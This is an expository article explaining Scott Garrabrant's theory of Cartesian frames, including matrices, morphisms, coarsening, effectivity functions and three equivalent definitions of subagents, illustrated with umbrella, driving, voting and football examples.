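# How Cartesian frames represent agents within larger agents

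## Agents, environments and possible worlds in a Cartesian frame

A Cartesian frame describes a situation mathematically by splitting it into an agent, which chooses from a set of options, and an environment, which covers everything else that affects the outcome. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the theory in 2020. The same situation can be split in many ways, and much of the theory concerns how these splits relate, in particular how the agent in one can be part of the agent in another.

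In football, a midfielder choosing between a pass and a shot is an agent. Her environment includes the ball, the pitch, the opposing side and her ten teammates, because the teammates' actions affect the result and she does not choose them. The team is also an agent, which can press high up the pitch or sit back and defend. In a description of the team, the agent includes those ten teammates.

Ordinary (non-cooperative) game theory cannot treat a pass as both the midfielder's choice and her team's in one model, because each choice in a game belongs to exactly one player. Such overlaps are common in organisations. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a personal assistant who belongs to a company's sales department and to the company, but not to its finance department. The paper calls the assistant a subagent of both the sales department and the company, which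 roughly means an agent whose choices help determine what the larger agent does.

### Where the theory came from

The theory grew out of a criticism of how researchers model rational agents. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the first in a series of posts, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as the rest of it, is too small to hold a full model of it in her head, and has no clearly defined channel through which she interacts with it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and they found dualistic assumptions throughout the leading theories of rational agency, including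 AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.

When an agent is part of the world, we have to specify where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. They note that whether a decision by one robot controls both depends on how we draw the boundary around the agent making the decision.

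Garrabrant wrote about the boundary between agent and environment in a sequence of twelve posts in October and November 2020. The first, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), criticizes traditional models for taking the agent, the environment and a stable input-output relation between them as given, and for fixing one way of dividing the world into variables, with no means of switching to another. A Cartesian frame still separates an agent from an environment, as in Alexei's situation, but the separation is one possible way of looking at the world, and other frames can be used alongside it. In the slides for a talk that October, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant listed three "conceptual parents" of the idea: Hutter's agent model, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory.

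The 2021 paper presents part of the same theory. When announcing it, Garrabrant (2021) credited Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild with rewriting the material for philosophers. A Cartesian frame is the same thing as a Chu space, an older mathematical object closely tied to linear logic. Garrabrant gave it a second name to mark the interpretation in terms of agents.

### The frame and its matrix

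A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·). Each possible world is a complete outcome, at whatever level of detail the modeller has chosen. The set A contains the agent's options, the set E contains the environment's options, and · is a function from A × E to W. If the agent picks a and the environment's option is e, the resulting world is a · e.

When A and E are finite, a matrix holds the whole frame, with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option and a possible world in each cell. The standard example is a person who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing what the weather will be:

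| | rain (r) | sun (s) |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella (u)** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella (n)** | nr | ns |

So A = {u, n}, E = {r, s}, and W has four members. In the world ur, she has an umbrella and it rains, and the other three labels work the same way. The layout matches a textbook game table, except that the cells hold outcomes instead of payoffs.

Garrabrant avoids calling the elements of A "actions". They are ways the agent can choose to be, and one of them may be a single movement or a policy that covers a whole year. The elements of E need not be choices, since they can include events such as rain. An element of E can represent what other people decide or something the agent does not know, and the formalism treats both cases identically.

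The image of a frame, Image(C), is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix. In the umbrella frame, the image is all of W. If the person owned no umbrella, the matrix would lose its top row and the image would shrink to {nr, ns}, although ur and us would still be members of W.

Every frame also has a dual, C\*, which swaps agent and environment. Formally C\* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e, and the effect on the matrix is to transpose it:

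| | umbrella (u) | no umbrella (n) |
|---|---|---|
| **rain (r)** | ur | nr |
| **sun (s)** | us | ns |

The four worlds are the same, but the weather now takes the agent's place. Garrabrant's *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) acknowledges that this may be strange, because "possible" can mean something different on each side of the matrix. She can choose whether to carry an umbrella, but rain is possible only in the sense that she cannot rule it out. Taking the dual swaps these two senses. The dual is useful because it turns any definition about agents into a matching definition about environments. It also suits the study of agents within larger agents, where a person's teammates are part of the environment in her frame but agents in their own.

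### What an agent can make happen

A property of the world, such as "she has an umbrella", corresponds to the subset S of W containing the worlds in which it holds. An agent can ensure S if some option makes S true whatever the environment does, meaning that there is an a in A with a · e in S for every e in E. It can prevent S if some option makes S false whatever the environment does. It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it. In the matrix, an agent can ensure S if all the entries in some row are in S, prevent S if all the entries in some row are outside S, and control S if there is a row of each kind.

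The person in the umbrella frame controls whether she has an umbrella, {ur, us}, because the top row is entirely inside that set and the bottom row is entirely outside it. She can neither ensure nor prevent rain, {ur, nr}, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one. If the umbrella works, the worlds where she stays dry are {ur, us, ns}. She can ensure that set by taking the umbrella, but she cannot prevent it, because leaving the umbrella at home gets her wet only if it rains. She therefore does not control whether she stays dry.

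The four possible worlds have sixteen subsets. She can ensure seven of them and controls two, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, which are complements and so correspond to the same yes-or-no question. In the dual frame, the agent controls {ur, nr} and {us, ns}, that is, whether it rains.

Suppose now that she sees the weather before she leaves. Her options are then policies, and there are four of them:

| | rain (r) | sun (s) |
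|---|---|---|
| **always umbrella** | ur | us |
| **never umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns |
| **umbrella only if it is sunny** | nr | us |

She now controls two further sets: {ur, ns}, where her umbrella matches the weather, and {nr, us}, where it doesn't. Seeing the forecast enlarges A but leaves E and W unchanged. Garrabrant declines to treat the top two rows as her real options and the bottom two as mere combinations of them. Someone who thought of the basic choice as "match the rain" or "match the sun" would see the top two rows as the combinations.

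An agent can lose all control when a single column is added to its frame. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the person is born, so that every row of that column contains the same world m. The person then controls nothing, because m appears in every row. She cannot prevent any set that contains m or ensure any set that leaves it out. She can still ensure the conditional property {ur, us, m}, "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella". An agent with no control in the strict sense may therefore have plenty of influence, and what it can ensure or prevent often describes it better than what it controls.

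### Comparing one frame with another

To relate agents to each other, the theory needs a way to relate whole frames. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce it with a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. The seaside road has a view when the sun is out, has no view under cloud, and makes her late in the rain. The highway is always on time. Later she discovers a country road, as fast as the highway, with a nice view in any weather. The possible worlds here are numbers that say how much she likes the result:

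| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Call the frame with only the seaside road and the highway C, and the frame with all three roads D.

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of maps. The map g : A → B carries agent options forward, from C to D. The map h : F → E carries environment options backward, from D to C. For every a in A and every f in F they must satisfy

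a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f.

The equation lets C's agent act in D's environment. Let a be an option for C's agent and f an option for D's environment. Translating f into C with h gives the world a · h(f), and translating a into D with g gives the world g(a) ⋆ f. A morphism from C to D exists when some g and h make these two worlds the same for every a and f.

For the driver, let g send each of the two old roads to itself and let h send each kind of weather to itself. The seaside road and rain give world 1 in both frames, and the other five combinations also agree, so this is a morphism from C to D. There is no morphism from D to C, because it would have to send the country road to a row of C whose worlds equal 6, and 6 does not appear in C.

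A morphism from C to D preserves what the agent can ensure. If option a ensures S in C, then g(a) ensures S in D, because every world g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which lies in S. The same argument shows that morphisms preserve what the agent can prevent, and hence what it can control. With two roads, the best result the driver can guarantee is a 5, by taking the highway, but adding the third road lets her guarantee a 6. She also gains control over whether the result is exactly 5. She could not prevent a 5 before, because both of the old roads lead to a 5 when it is cloudy.

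Garrabrant accordingly reads a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* cautions that "stronger" covers both having more options and having fewer environments to worry about, which need not go together. Its example is a student deciding whether to study for a test. If she does not study, she gets a C+. If she does, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and on whether her teacher is typical or demanding. Yesterday she could also have chosen to copy someone else's answers for a sure A+, but she has since ruled that out. There is a morphism from her frame today to her frame yesterday, which had an extra row. There is also a morphism from her frame today to the frame she would have if she knew that the teacher was demanding, which has fewer columns. There is no morphism in either direction between the frame with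 the extra row and the frame with fewer columns.

Two frames can each be at least as strong as the other and still describe different situations. Suppose that in a large frame the agent and environment have two options each, and the outcome is w₀ unless both pick their second option, in which case it is w₁. In a small frame, each has a single option and the outcome is always w₀. There is a morphism in each direction. The small frame is at least as strong as the large one because its environment is, in effect, the large frame's environment restricted to its first option. The large frame is at least as strong as the small one because its agent can do everything the small frame's agent can, and has one more option. The situations differ because w₁ can happen only in the large frame.

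### Duplicate options and levels of detail

The theory therefore requires more than a pair of morphisms for two frames to count as the same. Two agent options a₀ and a₁ are duplicates if a₀ · e = a₁ · e for every e in E, meaning their rows are identical. Duplicate environment options have identical columns. Deleting all but one copy of each row and column gives what Garrabrant calls the biextensional collapse of the frame. Two frames C and D are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their collapses match apart from their row and column labels.

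Suppose the person in the rain owns a red umbrella and a blue one. Her matrix then has three rows, but two of them are "ur, us", because the four worlds in W do not differ in umbrella colour. Deleting one of these identical rows gives the original frame, so the two frames are equivalent. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, two acts with the same outcomes are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. The frame with w₁ has no duplicate rows or columns, so it keeps two of each after collapse and is not equivalent to the frame with a single cell.

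Whether two rows are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If W recorded the colour of the umbrella, the red row and the blue row would differ. Coarsening reduces the detail using a map p : W → V that sends each detailed world to a less detailed one, with every member of V the image of at least one detailed world. Given a frame (A, E, ·) over W, the coarsened frame keeps the same A and E and replaces each cell by its image under p, so a ⋆ e = p(a · e). In the paper's example, an agent may ask for chocolate or not, and the environment may have only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. Each detailed world specifies which snack the agent gets. Across the four environments, the agent gets orange, apple, orange, apple if it does not ask, and orange, apple, chocolate, chocolate if it does. If p keeps only the agent's enjoyment, 2 for either fruit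 and 3 for chocolate, the rows become 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, 3, and only two of the four columns remain distinct. Coarsening keeps equivalent frames equivalent and can also make inequivalent frames equivalent.

### What a frame leaves out

A frame records what an agent could do, but it contains no probabilities, preferences or prediction of which option the agent will take. When the driver has two roads to choose from, her enjoyment is 2 higher on the seaside road than on the highway if it is sunny, 4 lower if it rains and the same if it is cloudy. To maximise her expected enjoyment, she should take the seaside road only if sun is more than twice as likely as rain, but the frame cannot represent that likelihood. The formalism also gives her no reason to prefer the country road to the highway, although it is better in all weathers. Her numbers only label outcomes, and she needs a separate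 theory of choice to treat them as reasons.

Garrabrant deliberately left these things out to build what *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls "a calculus of what the agent could do", to which utilities and facts about behaviour could be added later. Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over environments as future work, and expect utility to be easier to add. The theory also assumes that the agent can choose freely among the members of A, and it assumes the split into A and E within any one frame. In episode 9 of the podcast AXRP (2021), Garrabrant said that he finished the sequence unsatisfied because the theory took the rule from A × E to W as given, and he thought it should be derived. Trying to derive it led him to finite factored sets, a later theory of how a bare set of possibilities breaks up into independent variables.

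## One vote described for a single voter, a pair and the whole group

In an example from Garrabrant's 2020 sequence, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party. They vote at the same time, each either for or against.

Each of the eight possible worlds specifies only who voted for the party. In J only Jack voted for it, in JK Jack and Kate did but Luke did not, and in JKL all three did. In 0 everyone voted against it.

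### Four frames for the same vote

In Jack's frame the agent chooses Jack's vote, and the votes of Kate and Luke belong to the environment. That gives two options and four environments:

| | neither Kate nor Luke for | only Kate for | only Luke for | Kate and Luke for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack for** | J | JK | JL | JKL |
| **Jack against** | 0 | K | L | KL |

If the agent is Jack and Kate together, it has four options, one for each combination of their votes. Only Luke's vote remains in the environment:

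| | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack and Kate for** | JK | JKL |
| **only Jack for** | J | JL |
| **only Kate for** | K | KL |
| **neither for** | 0 | L |

Kate's vote, which was part of the environment in Jack's frame, is part of the agent in the pair's frame. Suppose Jack votes for the party, Luke votes against it, and Kate switches from against to for. The world changes from J to JK in both frames. Jack's frame represents this as a change of column, which Jack can't control, while the pair's frame represents it as a change of row, which the pair can choose.

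When all three form the agent, nobody is left outside it. The frame has eight options and a single environment:

| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **all three for** | JKL |
| **only Jack and Kate for** | JK |
| **only Jack and Luke for** | JL |
| **only Kate and Luke for** | KL |
| **only Jack for** | J |
| **only Kate for** | K |
| **only Luke for** | L |
| **nobody for** | 0 |

The same function f(j, k, l), which maps the three votes to a world, fills in all these matrices. Jack's frame puts j on the agent's side and (k, l) on the environment's side. The pair's frame moves k to the agent's side, and the trio's frame puts all three votes there. Each world therefore appears exactly once in every frame, and the same three votes lead to the same world in all of them.

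The groups need not form a sequence in which each contains the one before. Kate could equally well team up with Luke:

| | Jack against | Jack for |
|---|---|---|
| **Kate and Luke for** | KL | JKL |
| **only Kate for** | K | JK |
| **only Luke for** | L | JL |
| **neither for** | 0 | J |

Kate's vote belongs to the agent in both the Kate-and-Luke frame and the Jack-and-Kate frame, although neither pair contains the other. The Kate-and-Luke frame is also the dual of Jack's frame, apart from the order of its rows and columns, because Jack's environment consists only of Kate's and Luke's votes. If the worlds also specified the weather, the agent in the dual of Jack's frame would choose the weather as well as Kate's and Luke's votes.

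### What each agent can make happen

Suppose that two votes are enough for a party. "There is a party" is then the set {JK, JL, KL, JKL}. The table shows whether each agent can ensure or prevent this property and several others. A dash means that the agent can do neither.

| | Jack | Jack and Kate | Kate and Luke | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack votes for** | controls | controls | – | controls |
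| **Kate votes for** | – | controls | controls | controls |
| **Jack and Kate vote the same way** | – | controls | – | controls |
| **at least one person votes for** | ensures only | ensures only | ensures only | controls |
| **the vote is unanimous** | – | prevents only | prevents only | controls |
| **there is a party** | – | controls | controls | controls |

Jack controls his own vote but not whether there is a party. If he votes for it, the result could be world J, which has no party, or JK, which has one. If he votes against it, the result could be world 0, which has no party, or KL, which has one. Each of his rows therefore contains worlds with a party and worlds without one. Jack and Kate together can ensure a party by both voting for it, since JK and JKL both have a party, and they can prevent one by both voting against it.

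Both pairs control the party, but Jack and Kate cannot ensure it while Kate and Luke prevent it, because the first requires Kate to vote for the party and the second requires her to vote against it. The two frames describe what each pair could do if it acted together, but do not specify which pair, if either, Kate will act with.

### Keeping only the result

Someone who cares only about whether there is a party can coarsen the eight worlds to two. The map p sends JK, JL, KL and JKL to "yes" and the other four worlds to "no". Jack's frame becomes:

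| | neither Kate nor Luke for | only Kate for | only Luke for | Kate and Luke for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack for** | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Jack against** | no | no | no | yes |

The two middle columns are now identical, because it no longer matters which of the other two voted for the party. Deleting one of them leaves three columns:

| | both others against | others split | both others for |
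|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack for** | no | yes | yes |
| **Jack against** | no | no | yes |

Jack's vote makes a difference only when the others split. This happens in two of the four columns before the deletion and in one of the three afterwards, although nothing about the vote has changed, so the number of columns does not give the probability that his vote matters.

In the frame for Jack and Kate, the rows "only Jack for" and "only Kate for" become identical, and deleting one of them leaves three options:

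| | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| **both against** | no | no |
| **one for, one against** | no | yes |
| **both for** | yes | yes |

In the middle row, Jack and Kate cancel each other out and leave the decision to Luke, which neither of them can do alone. Garrabrant and colleagues point to this kind of difference when they compare their approach with social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group preference. In Cartesian frames, a group can have options that its members lack, while in social choice theory the group and its members rank the same alternatives.

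The trio's frame shrinks from eight rows to two, "yes" and "no". The next table shows how many sets of worlds each agent can ensure and control at the two levels of detail. The eight detailed worlds have 256 subsets, and the two coarse worlds have four.

| | detailed: ensures | detailed: controls | coarse: ensures | coarse: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | 31 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Jack and Kate** | 175 | 110 | 3 | 2 |
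| **Kate and Luke** | 175 | 110 | 3 | 2 |
| **all three** | 255 | 254 | 3 | 2 |

Jack can ensure 31 sets of worlds. Sixteen contain his whole first row and sixteen contain his whole second row, but the set of all eight worlds belongs to both groups. He controls two sets, "Jack votes for" and its complement. At the coarse level, he can ensure only that there either is or is not a party, which is true whatever anyone does.

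Jack lacked control over the party even before the coarsening. Garrabrant's *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020) proves that an agent can ensure a property in the coarse frame exactly when it can ensure the matching property in the detailed one, and that the same holds for control. This is because an option's coarse row contains only "yes" exactly when its detailed row contains only worlds with a party. The coarsening does remove Jack's control over his own vote, because no set of coarse worlds corresponds to "Jack votes for".

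### Effectivity functions

Game theorists had spent decades describing what groups can force before Cartesian frames were introduced. In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982), Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg studied committees using effectivity functions. An effectivity function specifies, for each coalition (any group of players) and each set of outcomes, whether the coalition can force the outcome into that set.

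There is more than one way to make "can force" precise. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, uses a standard one called α-effectivity. A coalition C is α-effective for a set X if its members have a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever the other players do:

X ∈ E(C) if and only if there is a σ_C such that, for every σ_rest, o(σ_C, σ_rest) ∈ X.

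In this formula, σ_C is the coalition's joint strategy, σ_rest is a combination of strategies for everyone else, and o is the function that gives the outcome. If the coalition is the agent of a Cartesian frame and the other players are the environment, this is the definition of "ensure". E({Jack}) therefore consists of the 31 sets that Jack can ensure, and E({Jack, Kate}) consists of the 175 that the pair can ensure. The frame for the coalition with no members would have one row and eight columns, so E(∅) contains only the set of all eight worlds.

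Pauly also developed coalition logic, a formal language for such claims. In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002), [C]φ means "coalition C can bring about φ". In the vote, [{Jack, Kate}] party is true and [{Jack}] party is false.

The detailed vote closely resembles an older example in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998), in which two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. Each person can settle only the colour of their own shirt, but together they can force any of the four outcomes. Peleg then lets the second person see the first one's shirt before choosing. The second person can now force the shirts to match, which was impossible when they chose at the same time. Jack would gain a similar power by voting last, since he could make his vote match Kate's. He still would not control the party, because Kate and Luke settle the result whenever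 they agree.

Many effectivity functions, including those that come from games like this one, are superadditive. If groups C and D have no members in common, and C can force X and D can force Y, then together they can force X ∩ Y. Jack can force {J, JK, JL, JKL} and Kate can force {K, JK, KL, JKL}, so together they can force the overlap, {JK, JKL}. There is a party in both of those worlds, so the pair's power to ensure a party follows from what each member can force alone. At the coarse level, Jack and Kate can each force only {yes, no}, so superadditivity shows only that the pair can force {yes, no}, although together they can in fact force "yes". This will matter later, when the problem is to compute a group's frame from its members' frames.

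The condition that C and D have no members in common is essential. Jack and Kate can force Kate to vote for the party, and Kate and Luke can force her to vote against it. If superadditivity applied to these two pairs, the trio could force her to vote both for and against it, which is impossible.

The level of detail also affects whether the vote looks like majority rule. Pauly calls an effectivity function majorative if every coalition with more than half of the players can force whatever all the players together can force. The coarse vote meets this condition, because each pair can ensure the same three sets as the trio. The detailed vote does not, because the trio can ensure that the outcome is exactly JKL, but no pair can do so without the third person's vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) notes that an outcome may specify only the result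 of a vote or also how each person voted, and that neither level of detail is right or wrong in advance.

### What the matrix adds

Two agents can force the same sets and still have different frames. At the coarse level, Jack and Kate can force exactly what the trio can, but only the pair has the option of leaving the decision to Luke. That option makes no difference to the effectivity function, because it guarantees only {yes, no}.

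Pauly gives an example of two games where such an option matters. In one, player 1 either settles on outcome a or lets player 2 choose between b and c. In the other, player 2 first decides whether the alternative to a will be b or c, and player 1 then chooses between a and that alternative. The two games have the same effectivity function. These are player 1's options in the second game:

| | player 2 offers b | player 2 offers c |
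|---|---|---|
| **always take a** | a | a |
| **take a over b, but c over a** | a | c |
| **take b over a, but a over c** | b | a |
| **never take a** | b | c |

In the first game, player 1 has only the top and bottom rows. The second row guarantees "a or c", which adds nothing to what player 1 can force, because the top row already guarantees a. But a player who likes c best and b least would want the second row, because in the first game they can try for c only by risking b. Pauly concludes that when preferences are considered, we may not want to treat the two games as the same.

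Jack's coarse frame includes another detail missing from a list of what he can force. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses the voting rules of the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve of the seventeen votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other five countries' votes always added up to an even number. If they fell short of twelve, they came to at most ten, and Luxembourg could raise the total only to eleven.

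If the outcomes are "adopted" and "not adopted", Luxembourg alone can force neither, and the same is true of Jack and his party. But Luxembourg's two rows are identical, so its frame collapses to a single option, whereas Jack's two rows differ in the column where the others split. The effectivity function reflects this difference only in its entries for larger coalitions. Adding Luxembourg to a coalition never increases what the coalition can force, while adding Jack to Kate does.

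An effectivity function contains information that a single frame lacks, because it starts from a fixed list of players and covers every coalition of them. A frame describes one agent and need not mention any players. Without its labels, the four-row matrix for Jack and Kate could equally describe one person with four options.

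## What it means for one agent to be part of another

Describing Jack as part of the pair he forms with Kate requires comparing his frame with the pair's. Garrabrant's *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines when the agent of a frame C is a subagent of the agent of a frame D, written C ◃ D, where both frames are over the same set W of possible worlds. If C ◃ D, then D's agent is a superagent of C's agent.

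The post gives three definitions and proves them equivalent. Garrabrant presents the currying definition as the easiest to understand, the covering definition as the easiest to use, and the categorical definition as the most elegant.

### Helping to decide what the larger agent does

Under the currying definition, C is a subagent of D if C's agent plays a game whose outcome is what D's agent does. A midfielder plays such a game with her teammates, because their choices together determine what the team does. To keep the example small, suppose that her only teammate is a striker. The team attacks if the midfielder passes forward and the striker runs, and otherwise it keeps hold of the ball. Their game is a frame, Z:

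| | striker runs | striker stays |
|---|---|---|
| **pass forward** | attack | hold |
| **pass back** | hold | hold |

The worlds of Z are the team's options. In the team's own frame, D, those options are the rows, the rival team provides the columns, and the cells contain what happens in the match:

| | rivals press | rivals sit back |
|---|---|---|
| **attack** | goal | ball lost |
| **hold** | ball lost | ball kept |

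We can combine the two frames to find out how the midfielder's choice affects the match. Let D = (B, F, ⋆), and let Z = (Y, X, ⋄) be a frame over B, so that y ⋄ x is always an option for D's agent. The combined frame is D°(Z) = (Y, X × F, •), where

y • (x, f) = (y ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

To fill in a cell, first look up in Z what the team does, and then look up in D what happens as a result:

| | striker runs, rivals press | striker runs, rivals sit back | striker stays, rivals press | striker stays, rivals sit back |
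|---|---|---|---|---|
| **pass forward** | goal | ball lost | ball lost | ball kept |
| **pass back** | ball lost | ball kept | ball lost | ball kept |

If the midfielder passes forward and the striker runs, the team attacks. If the rivals press, the attack leads to a goal, which is the outcome in the top left cell.

C is a subagent of D if C ≃ D°(Z) for some frame Z over B. Garrabrant describes Z as a "zoomed-in" picture, in which the player interacts only with the team, and C as a "zoomed-out" picture, in which the player's environment also includes the rivals. The result depends on the player's choice y, the teammates' choice x and the rivals' choice f. The team's frame assigns y and x to the agent and f to the environment, while the player's frame assigns only y to the agent and moves x to the environment with f. Regrouping a function's inputs in this way is called currying.

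D° works in the opposite direction to coarsening. Describing the match as "attack" leaves out what the rivals do, and D° adds this by splitting each column of Z into one column for each of the rivals' options. If the rivals had only one option, D°(Z) would just replace each team option in Z with its result. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves that D° turns equivalent frames into equivalent frames, so duplicate rows or columns in Z make no difference.

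The game Z may have only one player, and it need not use all of D's options. Suppose the driver with three roads rules out the country road. Let Z have one row for each of the other two roads and a single column. Then D°(Z) is the two-road frame, so the driver who has ruled out a road is a subagent of the driver who hasn't. Garrabrant argues that this relationship and the one between a player and a team are best thought of as special cases of one concept, and cites the definition's simplicity as partial support.

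### Checking every environment

The currying definition requires us to find a suitable Z, while the covering definition uses morphisms instead. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). C is a subagent of D if, for every e in E, some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some f in F satisfy h(f) = e. In other words, the morphisms from C to D together reach every column of C.

Each of the striker's choices gives a morphism for the midfielder. If the striker runs, g sends "pass forward" to "attack" and "pass back" to "hold", while h sends "rivals press" to "striker runs, rivals press" and "rivals sit back" to "striker runs, rivals sit back". If the striker stays, h maps to the other two columns.

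We can test this more strictly in the vote example because we can list every morphism. A morphism from Jack's frame to the frame for Jack and Kate needs a map g from Jack's two votes to the pair's four options and a map h from Luke's two votes to Jack's four environments. There are sixteen maps of each kind, so there are 256 possible pairs.

Suppose that g sends "Jack for" to "Jack and Kate for". This choice determines the rest of g and all of h. If Luke votes against, the pair's frame gives the world JK. Jack's top row contains JK only in the column "only Kate for", so h must send "Luke against" to that column. For the same reason, h must send "Luke for" to "Kate and Luke for". If Jack votes against in the column "only Kate for", the world is K, so g must send "Jack against" to the pair's option "only Kate for".

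If g instead sends "Jack for" to "only Jack for", the rest follows in the same way, with Kate voting against. The pair's other two options are ruled out, because Jack votes against in both of them. That leaves exactly two morphisms, one for each way that Kate can vote:

| | Kate for | Kate against |
|---|---|---|
| **g(Jack for)** | Jack and Kate for | only Jack for |
| **g(Jack against)** | only Kate for | neither for |
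| **h(Luke against)** | only Kate for | neither Kate nor Luke for |
| **h(Luke for)** | Kate and Luke for | only Luke for |

The bottom two rows contain all four of Jack's environments, so Jack is a subagent of the pair he forms with Luke. Garrabrant's *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) does the corresponding count for Jack and this pair, and also finds that two of the 256 pairs of maps are morphisms.

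Jack needs both morphisms because each reaches only two of his four environments. In an appendix, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the covering condition as equivalent to having a single morphism whose h reaches all of E. Jack's frame is a counterexample, because h has only two inputs here and so cannot reach all four environments. The formal definition in the same appendix correctly allows a different morphism for each environment.

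There is no morphism from Jack and Kate's frame back to Jack's. Morphisms preserve what an agent can ensure, and Jack and Kate together can ensure that Kate votes for the party, while Jack alone cannot. For the same reason, there is no morphism in either direction between Jack and Kate's frame and Kate and Luke's. Only the first pair can ensure that Jack votes for the party, and only the second can ensure that Luke does. So neither pair is part of the other, even though Kate belongs to both.

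A single morphism from C to D shows that D's agent is at least as strong as C's, but C's agent may still not be a subagent of D's. Suppose the driver with two roads learns that it will be sunny. Her new frame has only the column for sun, which contains 7 for the seaside road and 5 for the highway. A morphism from her old frame to the new one sends each road to itself and sun to sun. But no morphism reaches the old column for rain, because that column contains a 1, which does not appear in the new frame. So her old self is not a subagent of her new self, even though her new self is stronger.

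More generally, if C ◃ D, then every world in C's matrix also appears in D's, because a · e = a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f.

### Passing through the larger agent

The categorical definition uses a frame called ⊥, or "bottom". Its agent has one option for each possible world w, and choosing w produces w. Its environment has a single option, j, so the agent alone determines which world results.

Each morphism from C to ⊥ corresponds to a column of C. The morphism sends j to some environment e, so by the morphism equation it must send each option a to the world a · e. Conversely, every e gives such a morphism. For example, the column "only Kate for" in Jack's frame corresponds to the morphism that sends "Jack for" to JK and "Jack against" to K.

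C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning we can split it into a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. In the earlier example of the column "only Kate for", the first step fixes Kate's vote, turning "Jack for" into "Jack and Kate for" and "Jack against" into "only Kate for". The second step fixes Luke's vote, turning those options into JK and K. Jack therefore affects the world through what the pair does.

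The categorical and covering definitions are equivalent. A morphism from D to ⊥ corresponds to some f in F, and a morphism from C to D maps f to h(f). Their composite is the morphism for e exactly when h(f) = e. So every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D exactly when every environment of C is covered.

### Why the currying definition agrees with the others

Suppose that the morphisms from C to D cover every environment of C. To construct a suitable Z, let its agent have the same options as C's agent, and let X, the set of its environments, be the set of all morphisms from C to D. Define

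a ⋄ (g, h) = g(a).

Each column of D°(Z) corresponds to a morphism (g, h) and an element f of F. Its entry in row a is g(a) ⋆ f, which equals a · h(f) because (g, h) is a morphism, so the column is a copy of column h(f) in C. Every column of C has at least one such copy, so the two frames match after we delete duplicates.

For Jack and the pair, this Z appears in the top half of the table of morphisms. Its rows are Jack's votes, its columns are Kate's, and its cells are the pair's options. The construction recovers the game between Jack and Kate from two matrices, without information about who the other member is.

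In the other direction, start with a frame Z = (Y, X, ⋄) and suppose that C is D°(Z). For each x in X, define

g_x(y) = y ⋄ x and h_x(f) = (x, f).

These two maps form a morphism from D°(Z) to D, because g_x(y) ⋆ f and y • (x, f) both equal (y ⋄ x) ⋆ f. Every environment of D°(Z) is a pair (x, f), and h_x maps f to that pair, so the morphisms cover all the environments. If C is only equivalent to D°(Z), it may have duplicate columns that these morphisms miss. Garrabrant's proof handles this by changing h at a single f so that h(f) is the missing duplicate. The columns are identical, so the result is still a morphism.

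There is also a formalisation of the sequence's results in HOL, an interactive theorem prover, which allows a computer to check the proofs.

### Chains of agents

Every agent is a subagent of itself, because the identity morphism, which sends every option and every environment to itself, alone covers all the environments. A reader of the post wished the symbol ◃ had a line under it, like ≤, because without one it seems to exclude this case. Equivalent frames are also subagents of each other.

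The relation is transitive as well: if C₀ ◃ C₁ and C₁ ◃ C₂, then C₀ ◃ C₂. To prove this, take any environment e₀ of C₀. Since C₀ ◃ C₁, there are a morphism (g, h) from C₀ to C₁ and an environment e₁ of C₁ such that h(e₁) = e₀. Since C₁ ◃ C₂, there are a morphism (g′, h′) from C₁ to C₂ and an environment e₂ of C₂ such that h′(e₂) = e₁. Applying g and then g′ carries options from C₀ to C₂, and applying h′ and then h carries environments back. Together these maps form a morphism from C₀ to C₂, because for every option a of C₀ and every environment f of C₂,

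a ·₀ h(h′(f)) = g(a) ·₁ h′(f) = g′(g(a)) ·₂ f,

where the subscripts show which frame's rule applies. The combined morphism sends e₂ to h(h′(e₂)) = e₀. This works for any e₀, so C₀ ◃ C₂.

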